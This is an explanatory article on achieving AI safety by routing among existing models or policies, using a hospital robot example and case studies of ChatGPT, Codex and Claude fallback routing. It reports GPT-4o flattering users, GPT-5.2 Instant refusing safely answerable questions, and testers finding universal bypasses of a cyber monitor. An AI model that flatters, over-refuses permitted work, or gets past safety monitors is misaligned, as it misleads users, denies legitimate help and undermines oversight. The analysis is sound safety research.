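# Limits of Behavioural Coverage When Safety Depends on Choosing Among Existing Policies

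## What does it mean to get safety by choosing among existing policies?

Operators of AI systems often face a safety requirement that developers had not specified when they trained the system. They can retrain it, or they can leave every trained model unchanged and change which one acts, for instance by sending risky requests to a different model or switching a machine to a gentler mode. Choosing is usually quicker, but it works only if one of the available options meets the new requirement. Systems that choose in this way include chatbots such as ChatGPT that route requests between models, and robots that pick among trained behaviours. Mixture-of-experts networks also do this, using a small gating component to send each piece of text to a few specialised layers, as do switching controllers, which switch a machine from one control law to another.

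A hospital might use a delivery robot to carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards. The manufacturer trained three driving styles. Direct takes the shortest route, Cautious slows down and swings wide around people, and Quiet keeps to the back corridors. After an accident, the hospital forbids the robot to cross wet floors, something nobody had thought about during training.

Each driving style is a *policy*, a rule (usually a trained model) that maps a situation to an action or, in a chatbot, to a reply. The three styles together form the *policy set*. The *selector* picks among them and could be a scheduling program, a learned scoring rule, a second model that checks proposals, or a porter with a switch. The ban is the *requirement*, a condition on behaviour. A robot that never leaves its dock never crosses a wet floor, so the ban is only interesting if the robot also has to deliver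 the medicine.

### States, costs and limits

Researchers usually describe such problems in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scored experience. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, who is in the way, and whether the tiles ahead are wet. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as braking or turning left. *Reward* is a number given for doing the job well, which here means delivering quickly. *Cost* is a separate number for what the robot should avoid. Here it is 1 each time the robot rolls onto a wet floor and 0 otherwise.

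Floors are wet on some mornings and dry on others, so the cost of a delivery varies. Its *expected value* is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely each course of events is. A *cost limit* is a ceiling on that average. The standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

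where $\pi$ is the policy, $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the cost of its action at step $t$, $d$ is the limit, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks costs that lie further in the future. For one short delivery $\gamma$ can be 1, and $J_c$ is then the average number of wet-floor crossings per trip.

A limit of this kind allows individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must not overheat, where the constraint keeps the average cost over many runs below a threshold but does not rule out overheating in any single run. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as the torque limit on a robot arm that can be ruined by exceeding the limit once. A hospital would therefore need an instantaneous constraint to rule out an event entirely,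 but could use a cost limit if the event only had to be rare.

Choosing among existing policies changes only which of them acts, and when, and leaves the policies themselves the same. Training, by contrast, changes a policy by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its behaviour scores better, which may produce behaviour that no earlier model had.

### Three failures

Suppose the hospital runs each style for a month and counts. The figures are invented.

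| Driving style | Minutes per delivery | Wet-floor crossings per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 30 |
| Cautious | 9 | 12 |
| Quiet | 11 | 2 |

If the hospital allows 5 crossings per 100 deliveries, Quiet is adequate. A selector that still ranks the styles by speed will choose Direct. This is a *selection error*, which means that the selector picks a different option even though an adequate one exists. Rewriting the scoring rule fixes this error.

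Suppose the hospital lowers the limit to 1 per 100. No style meets it, because the cleaners mop the main ward entrance every morning and all three styles learned to enter there and never take the dry side ramp. This is a *coverage gap*, meaning that nothing the policy set can produce meets the requirement. Even a flawless selector using the exact figures in the table can do no better than Quiet, which crosses wet floors twice as often as the hospital allows. Alternating styles between deliveries only averages their rates, though switching mid-route can sometimes do more. To meet the new limit, someone has to make a policy that uses the ramp.

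The textbook formulation makes this case easy to miss. Kushwaha and colleagues define the feasible policy set as all policies whose expected cost stays within the limit, and they assume that the set has at least one member. The assumption is true for the hospital because a policy that uses the ramp is possible. But the set is drawn from every conceivable policy, so the assumption can be true even if none of the three policies the hospital owns is in the set.

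The remaining failure is a *silent failure*, in which the system returns an ordinary-looking choice and raises no alarm. For example, the selector returns Quiet, the medicine arrives, and the log records a normal delivery. Both selection errors and coverage gaps can be silent.

A method close to the robot example shows how easily this happens. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train several policies in advance: one to maximise reward, one to minimise cost, and optionally others in between. The operator sets the cost limit only at deployment. At each step, the selector gets an action from every policy and keeps those whose estimated future cost, added to the cost so far, stays within the limit. It then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If no action qualifies, it takes the one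 with the lowest estimated cost. This fallback is sensible, but the output in both cases is just an action, with no indication of whether it meets the limit or is only the least bad option.

The theorem says that if the cost estimates are perfect and the set contains a cost-minimising policy, expected cost stays below the larger of the limit and the lowest achievable cost, up to a term for randomness in the environment. If the lowest achievable cost is above the limit, the requirement fails even though the theorem holds.

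In experiments by Chemingui and colleagues, the better of two versions of their method stayed within the limit on 33 of 38 simulated driving and movement tasks when the limit was 20 or 40, depending on the simulator. When they changed only the limit, to 5 or 10, without retraining, the count fell to 18. They point out that the benchmark was designed for looser limits. The counts also don't show how many failures occurred because no trained policy was safe enough and how many because the selector misjudged which policies would stay within the limit.

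### How much a better selector can do

Language models allow a cleaner separation, because researchers can check every candidate answer against a key. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small models attempt each problem four times. The usual selector returns the most common of the four answers. A perfect selector, which returns a correct answer whenever one of the four is correct, would beat it by 6 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, 12 on a harder mathematics set and 18 on an engineering entrance exam. These differences are the most that better selection could add. "A selector constrained to the candidates cannot invent an answer the solver never produced," they write, so problems on which all four attempts fail do not contribute to the difference.

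The procedure's accuracy depends a good deal on the quality of the selector, here a *verifier*, which is a model or test that judges whether a proposed answer is acceptable. Accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points when the verifier was a stronger model, but fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points when the original model checked its own attempts. To save money, the procedure calls the verifier only when the four answers differ, so if all four give the same wrong answer, it goes out unchecked.

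Pools of different models show the same division. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, put 14,469 questions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine were right on 52.50% of the questions and all nine were wrong on 12.81%. A *router*, which assigns each request to a model, can affect the result only on the other 34.69%, where some models were right and others were wrong. A better router would not reduce the share that every model gets wrong, though newer models probably would. The tests did not directly measure safety.

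An operator who watches a single error rate can miss the difference between coverage gaps, where no model in the pool can answer correctly, and selection errors, where the router passes over a model that can. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines $G(x)$ as the set of models in the pool that answer query $x$ correctly, and counts a misrouting whenever the router picks a model outside $G(x)$. Every pick counts as a misrouting when $G(x)$ is empty, so the misrouting rate includes both kinds of failure, and a team could spend months improving its router to reduce failures that no router can fix. *RACER* describes standard routers as "ill-equipped" for the empty case and adds an explicit "none of these" option to the pool. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, points out that passing a query up to a stronger, more expensive model is wasteful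 when no model in the pool can answer it.

Physical robots have this problem too. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) sample several motions from one trained policy and use a vision-language model, which reads images and text, as a verifier to choose the motion that fits the instruction. Asking the user can resolve an ambiguous instruction, but when the policy cannot do the task, every sampled motion is bad. Verifiers whose stated confidence did not match their accuracy would still pick one of these motions instead of stopping.

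### Three meanings of "coverage"

The literature uses *coverage* for three different things, often without specifying which, and a system can have one and lack another.

A set of policies has *behavioural coverage* if, used in a stated way, it can produce behaviour that meets the requirement. The method of use has to be stated because policies that are each inadequate may still be adequate in combination. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses "coverage" in nearly this sense, for what a model could ever produce, and contrasts it with selection, which determines the answer a user gets. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that more samples can make a useful action more likely to appear without making it easier to recognise. Recognising it takes a further signal, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof.

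*Data coverage* is the degree to which recorded data represent the situations and actions a policy would encounter. The term comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed log and never experiments. When the learned policy strays from what the log contains, its estimates become extrapolations and can be badly wrong, as Chemingui and colleagues explain. The hospital might have excellent data coverage of the wrong behaviour, such as ten thousand logged trips through the mopped entrance.

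*Prediction-set coverage* is a statistical guarantee for a selector that returns a shortlist instead of a single pick. It sets a minimum probability that the shortlist contains the right entry, which Yuan and colleagues set at 85% for their robots. In their method, and in that of Hao and colleagues, "none of these" counts as the right entry when every option is bad. Under the stricter limit, a hospital selector could therefore have perfect prediction-set coverage by returning "none of these" every time, even though the three driving styles have no behavioural coverage.

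### Why operators choose instead of retraining

Speed is the reason companies give most openly. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Flagged requests went to a *fallback* policy, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned the classifiers broadly in order to release "both safely and quickly". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, states that holding the model back until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". By then the company had made the newer Opus 5 the fallback and retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the fallback by about 85% in its tests. The practice continued after that launch. According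 to Anthropic's help pages, Opus 5.5 may pass flagged requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8.

Behavioural coverage is fairly easy to achieve here because the requirement is to withhold dangerous help, and a weaker model can give less of it. A weaker model would have no such advantage if the requirement were to demonstrate a new skill.

Retraining also costs money each time, and new requirements can arrive faster than anyone could train for them. In the comparison by Chemingui and colleagues, all but one of the competing methods needed a separately trained agent for every cost limit. Their own method needed two full training runs, plus a much cheaper step for each further policy. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) write in *CS-Pi* that "retraining for every new constraint is impractical." They give the example of a robot arm that has to open a drawer without touching the wine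 glass next to it, and no training set contains every glass in every kitchen.

A known model also has the advantage of having already been tested. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had looked good in the company's evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. The company returned to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A corrected model would have needed new training and another round of the evaluations that had missed the problem.

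This is a good reason to prefer a known model, but a weaker one than it seems. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so the older version had not passed one either, and the case for it rested on experience in use. An existing policy was tested against the requirements of its time. Quiet, for example, may have run for a thousand hours without a collision, but nobody checked the floor during those hours.

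## What happened when ChatGPT met new safety requirements by switching models?

In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an older version of GPT-4o to remove an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users. This did not settle how ChatGPT should respond to people in acute distress, and OpenAI's first response to that problem was to switch models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a question at length before replying.

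ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models (a choice between whole models, unlike the routing inside a mixture-of-experts network). OpenAI had reason to expect better replies from the reasoning models because it had trained them with *deliberative alignment*, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick.

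### The switch and the complaints

Testing began in late September. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model when a user asked. The trigger had also widened from the announcement's example of acute distress to what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics".

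The Decoder reported that even harmless personal prompts often triggered the switch. It relied on *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a user's investigation that traced some rerouted prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

Many of the complaints were that ChatGPT didn't clearly tell users when it switched models. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user objects that the screen still showed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had taken over. A user in another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), says that hovering over a tiny information icon revealed the switch on the desktop version, but that the mobile app gave no indication. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner might notice the switch only from a change in tone. TechRadar's *OpenAI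 responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many paying users as angry about losing the model they had selected.

Some false alarms were unavoidable because the most serious conversations are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector flags 90% of those messages and 1% of all others (both rates are invented). In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 out of 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease. ChatGPT's router covered a broader class of conversations, so its ratio of false alarms to correct flags was probably lower, but a router that rarely misses a crisis will still interrupt many ordinary conversations.

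### The retrained default

On 3 October OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default chat model, which it had retrained to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to help. In the same entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said that sensitive conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model when a user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. The company gave speed as the reason and wrote that Instant now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these types of questions".

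So the September arrangement lasted only a few weeks. Routing continued, but to a newly trained model. A person chatting with GPT-4o could get the new behaviour without OpenAI retraining GPT-4o.

To retrain the model, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the models' answers. Staff also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each kind of sensitive conversation, and used them to train and evaluate the model.

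### What the scores show

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a safety report published in November 2025 with the next generation of models, gives comparable scores for the models involved in the switching. Each score below is the share of test conversations in which an automated grader found nothing that OpenAI's rules disallow, so higher is better. The mental-health test covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the emotional-reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

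| Test | August default | GPT-5 Thinking | Retrained default (3 October) | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.684 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.785 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.893 | 0.959 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Take the mental-health row. Before October a router could leave a conversation with the August default or hand it to GPT-5 Thinking. If it hands over a share $r$ of the test conversations, and the ones it catches are no harder or easier than the rest, the expected score is

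$$S = r \cdot 0.466 + (1 - r) \cdot 0.251$$

With $r = 0.9$ this is about 0.44. With a perfect detector it is 0.466, so Thinking would still fail on more than half of the conversations, compared with 5.6% for the retrained default. Switching to Thinking was better than doing nothing, but no improvement in detection could have lowered the failure rate to that of the retrained default.

A more capable selector could go beyond detecting distress by reading one reply from each model and sending whichever was acceptable. Its score could be at most 0.717, the sum of the two models' scores, and it would reach that only if the models never both succeeded on the same conversation. Even that maximum is far below 0.944. With one reply from each of these two models, the mental-health result is therefore a coverage gap at any standard above 0.717.

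The same sum for emotional reliance exceeds 1, so it sets no ceiling on a selector's score. The better single model scores 0.812, against 0.986 after retraining. A perfect selector reading both replies could have come close to the retrained model, or fallen well short, depending on how often the two models failed on the same conversations, which the published averages don't show.

On the two self-harm tests, however, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than the retrained default, with 0.959 to 0.893 on stated intent. The September plan was therefore better on these tests. OpenAI's statement that Instant did just as well understated Instant's performance on mental health and overstated it on self-harm.

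A likely explanation is that self-harm was an old requirement. OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests, but added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies only that October. On 27 October it also added guidance on delusions, mania and users' real-world relationships to the Model Spec, its public document on how models should behave. OpenAI says the additions made some longstanding goals more explicit. A model that is good at applying written safety rules has more of an advantage where those rules are detailed than where nobody has yet spelled out what a good reply would be.

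### How far to trust the tests

OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly. Many are very long and contain bad replies from past models, which a new model has to recover from. The August default's low score of 0.251 is partly a result of that choice. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the score does not mean that three in four distressed users got a harmful answer.

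The choice of cases also makes the retrained model look somewhat better than it is. If you give one model the conversations that another got wrong, it will tend to do better on them even if the two are about equally good overall. The shared guides add to this effect, because the retrained model had learned from descriptions of good behaviour close to the ones its examiners used.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real but smaller than the test scores imply. OpenAI estimated that, in actual use, the October update cut inadequate replies by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. On the mental-health test, failures fell by about 93%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another only 71%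 to 77% of the time, so what counts as a failure is partly a matter of professional opinion. None of these comparisons included GPT-5 Thinking.

The tests also changed between reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks before the GPT-5.1 report, gives the August default 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the later report gives the same model 0.688. The addendum also shows the October training raising the score for stated self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933, while the later report shows the two versions level. Differences of a few points, including Thinking's lead on self-harm intent, are therefore unreliable. The mental-health difference between Thinking and the retrained default is 48 points, much larger than any revision between the two reports.

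A bigger problem with the comparison is that it leaves out the model Lex identified. In the statement Willison reproduced, Turley named two possible destinations for sensitive messages: a reasoning model and a GPT-5 built to treat them "with extra care". The second fits the reports of a separate safety variant, but neither system card includes a score for it. If the variant did well, ChatGPT's full policy set in September may have had better behavioural coverage than the listed models suggest. The variant could even have been an early version of the October model, in which case training had already started to fill the gap. The calculation above applies only to GPT-5 Thinking and the August default.

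### Part of the gain slipped away

GPT-5.1 Instant, the next default, scored 0.883 on mental health and 0.945 on emotional reliance. OpenAI calls these slight regressions, but they look larger as failure rates, which rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the first test and from 1.4% to 5.5% on the second. Both scores were still far above those of the August default.

Early measurements on live users were mixed. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence in both results was low because such conversations are rare and the trials were small. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower on the emotional-reliance test but improved in live use, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI said it would keep measuring after launch and that routing to "specific safer models" was one possible further step.

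That remedy works only while a safer model remains available. OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March. A company that fills a coverage gap by training one model can reopen it by replacing that model, unless the replacement has to pass the same test. OpenAI had the test when it removed these models, but the test had not existed when the August default launched.

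Retraining the default model also has a drawback, because it changes the model's behaviour for everyone, including people who were never in distress. In its March 2026 announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could sound "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI does not attribute this to the October work, but routing can confine side effects of this kind to flagged conversations if the flags are accurate.

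### A reply between yes and no

OpenAI had encountered a similar gap within a single model a few months earlier. Developers had traditionally trained chatbots either to comply fully with a risky request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that neither response suits *dual-use* questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

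The paper's example is a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The person asking might run firework displays or be building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, fully answered a neutrally worded version but flatly refused one that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms. Judging intent better would not have helped much, because the neutral wording contained no reliable evidence of it.

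The situation called for a useful answer without the operational details. Choosing between full compliance and refusal cannot produce such an answer, and alternating between them would give some people the full instructions and others nothing. OpenAI therefore trained the model on three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a *safe completion* that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

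The second stage of training used a simple reward. For each reply $i$, one model scored safety, $s_i$, and another scored helpfulness, $h_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward was the product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

In an invented example, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that points to the relevant safety standards might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training then pushes the model towards the third reply. Helpfulness here includes offering sound alternatives and explaining a refusal well, so the model can earn a good reward even when it must decline.

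When asked the firework question, GPT-5 did not give the figures. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

To isolate the effect of the method, the team trained two otherwise matched models, one on refusals and one on safe completions. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They judged the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The gain was therefore mostly in helpfulness. In automated grading of a broader set of prompts, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help. The team thought this decline consisted mainly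 of less serious failures.

The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, although those two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

### Sending cyber requests to a weaker model

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then rates how dangerous it is. OpenAI used the result to, among other things, send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

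As with Anthropic's fallbacks, a weaker model suited the requirement, which was to keep advanced offensive help away from attackers. The Codex monitor had suitable options for both owners and intruders, but it lacked the information to distinguish them, because a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code reads the same from either. The problem with ChatGPT's router in September was instead that no listed model did well on the mental-health test.

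OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted that this would cause false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags were correct. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flags were false. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, so these figures don't show how often an average programmer got the weaker model.

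Users might not know at first that they had been switched to another model. In a forum post of 12 February, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying subscriber describes the model suddenly becoming slower and feeling different. The subscriber switched on detailed logging and found the name GPT-5.2 in the record of a completed response. The subscriber suggests the cybersecurity checks as a possible cause but doesn't establish this. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant complains of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quotes a message in which OpenAI said it planned to notify users when the checks had rerouted them.

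Legitimate defenders benefited somewhat from this arrangement. Paying users could use the new model for ordinary work from launch day, and a defender whose request set off the monitor could get an answer from a competent older model instead of a refusal. However, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI held back full access for developers who wanted to build the new model into their own software.

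They also lost the abilities they were most likely to want. OpenAI's report gives results on 11 simulated network attacks for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the listed model closest to the one in the subscriber's log. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 and GPT-5.2 Thinking completed 7. Security teams run attacks like these on their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. If a weaker model takes over such a test without the team knowing and finds nothing, the team may conclude that the system is secure. A refusal would have been less misleading, though it would have annoyed the team more.

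Even with these false alarms, the monitor did not catch everything. Outside testers hired to attack it spent 1,375 hours looking for general-purpose ways around it and found six that worked on every test prompt. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases that it should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI considered the risk acceptable because it had other safeguards, including the model's own training and action against suspicious accounts.

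OpenAI tried to help defenders by giving the selector the information it lacked. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, people who verified their identity could use the stronger model for work such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and malware analysis. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work". Verification moves some of that friction to before people get access, and it does not help defenders who cannot or will not apply.

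### Flagged requests in late 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic's products also switched models this way, and the company documented it openly. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains what happens when a Fable model, up to Fable 5.2, passes a flagged request to an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, whereas ChatGPT's switches in 2025 were temporary. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next.

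Some of this openness came only after complaints. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models were invisible. Anthropic later promised, in a statement from its developer account quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time.

Switching to a fallback model is no longer the only response to a flagged request. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning instead of passing them to a second model. Its developer interface switches models only if the customer has set up a fallback, and otherwise returns a code for the reason the model stopped. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error codes for suspicious cyber requests to its developer interface, and temporary loss of access when a customer's traffic passes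 certain thresholds. A program can detect an error code and alert someone, but it can't detect an unannounced switch when the substitute's answer looks ordinary.

Classifiers still flag some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new cyber classifier did so more often during routine coding and debugging. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Both companies expect their checks to flag some legitimate security work.

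Telling users about a switch does not make the fallback model more capable. Anthropic still advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, because so many of those questions end up with Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* directs life-science organisations to a verification programme that gives them access to the company's most capable models. A similar programme for cyber defence does not yet include Opus 5.5.

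## Which behaviours can a fixed set of policies produce?

The behaviours a set of policies can produce depend on how the operator uses it. For ChatGPT's September models, the ceiling was 0.466 when choosing a model in advance and at most 0.717 when choosing between finished replies. An operator can pick one policy and keep it, pick one at random for each run, switch policies from state to state, or blend them by averaging their actions or the numbers inside the models.

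The hospital's delivery robot shows how much the results can differ. Suppose it has two policies: A always keeps left and B always keeps right. The route to the ward leads through two corridors, and the cleaners have mopped the left half of corridor 1 and the right half of corridor 2. Each policy therefore crosses one wet stretch, A in corridor 1 and B in corridor 2. If each wet stretch adds a penalty of 1, the total penalty for a trip is 1 under either policy.

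Flipping a coin to choose A or B before each trip doesn't help, because both outcomes cost 1. Switching between corridors lowers the cost to 0 if B drives in corridor 1 and A in corridor 2, because the robot stays dry. The opposite switch costs 2. Averaging the two steering commands also costs 2, because the robot drives down the middle and some of its wheels roll through the wet half of each corridor.

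At the ward entrance, the cleaners have mopped the floor from wall to wall. A dry ramp runs along one side, but neither policy uses it.

| How the hospital uses A and B | Cost in the corridors | Cost including the entrance |
|---|---|---|
| A only, or B only | 1 | 2 |
| Coin flip before each trip | 1 | 2 |
| Best switching | 0 | 1 |
| Worst switching | 2 | 3 |
| Averaged steering | 2 | 3 |

If the hospital allows a cost of 1 per trip, only switching between A and B can meet the limit. If it allows 0.5, switching can't meet it either. A and B do the same thing at the entrance, so choosing between them there makes no difference.

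### Behaviour as shares of time

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of its time that it spends in each state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\rho^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P^\pi_t(s)$$

where $P^\pi_t(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1.

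The two corridors have four states: left 1, right 1, left 2 and right 2. We don't need discounting for a two-step trip, so A's occupancy is (½, 0, ½, 0) and B's is (0, ½, 0, ½). Each policy is now a point with one coordinate per state.

Many points are not achievable by any policy. The robot can't spend the whole trip in corridor 2, for example, because it has to pass through corridor 1 first. The achievable points form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. As Eysenbach and colleagues explain, any weighted average of achievable points is also achievable, and each corner has a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. For any assignment of costs to states, at least one policy with the lowest expected cost lies at a corner.

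For the two corridors, the polytope is a square. A and B are at opposite corners, and the best and worst ways of switching are at the other two.

### Why random choice only averages

To get a policy's expected cost, multiply the share of time it spends in each state by the cost of being there, and add up the results:

$$J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\,c(s)$$

If the cost also depends on the action, the same formula works with shares of state-action pairs. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this version. In both cases, the cost is linear in the occupancy.

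Suppose the operator picks policy $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and keeps it for the whole run. The resulting occupancy is the weighted average of the members' occupancies, so the expected cost is the weighted average of their costs:

$$J_c(\text{mixture}) = \sum_i \alpha_i J_c(\pi_i) \ge \min_i J_c(\pi_i)$$

An average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so choosing among the policies at random can't make the expected cost lower than that of the safest one. In the square, choosing between A and B by flipping a coin, fair or loaded, gives a point on the diagonal between them. The cost is 1 everywhere on that diagonal, which doesn't include the corner with cost 0.

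Random choice is still useful when the set already contains an adequate policy. Quiet, one of the three driving styles in the first example, meets a limit of 5 wet crossings per 100 deliveries but takes 11 minutes. Using Quiet for 70% of deliveries and Cautious for 30% gives exactly 5 crossings and reduces the average time to 10.4 minutes. No mixture of the three styles meets a limit of 1 crossing.

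Mixtures can do more when there are several limits. Suppose the hospital sets a separate limit of 0.5 wet crossings per trip for each corridor. A breaks the first limit and B breaks the second, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip meets both.

These are all statements about averages. If the hospital flips a coin before each trip, every trip through the corridors costs 1, but if it flips a coin at each corridor, a trip can cost 0, 1 or 2. The occupancy measure and the expected cost are the same in both cases, so a hospital that worries about unusually bad trips needs another way to distinguish the two methods.

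Mixing has one safety advantage over switching. Lindner and colleagues study safe drivers who all respect the same unwritten limits on expected cost. Any mixture of the drivers' behaviour must also respect those limits. A policy whose behaviour is not such a mixture has no such guarantee, because there are always possible limits that every driver respects and the policy breaks.

The best switch in the corridors is one of these outside policies. Suppose patients walk on the dry halves, and an unwritten rule lets the robot share only one corridor with them per trip. A and B both follow that rule, but the switch that keeps the robot dry breaks it by sharing both corridors with patients.

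### What switching adds

With three driving styles and 20 junctions at which they differ, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign a style to each junction. Switching can produce far more behaviours than the set has members, but only by combining actions that some member already takes. To find the safest behaviour that switching can produce, an engineer could remove the actions that no member would take in each state, then solve for the safest route using the remaining actions. If that route breaks the safety limit, no switching plan will meet it.

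If a good plan exists, the selector still has to find it. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) studies *max-following*, which acts at each state like the policy with the highest expected total reward from there on. If those expected rewards are known exactly, max-following always does at least as well as the best single policy in the set, and it may do considerably better.

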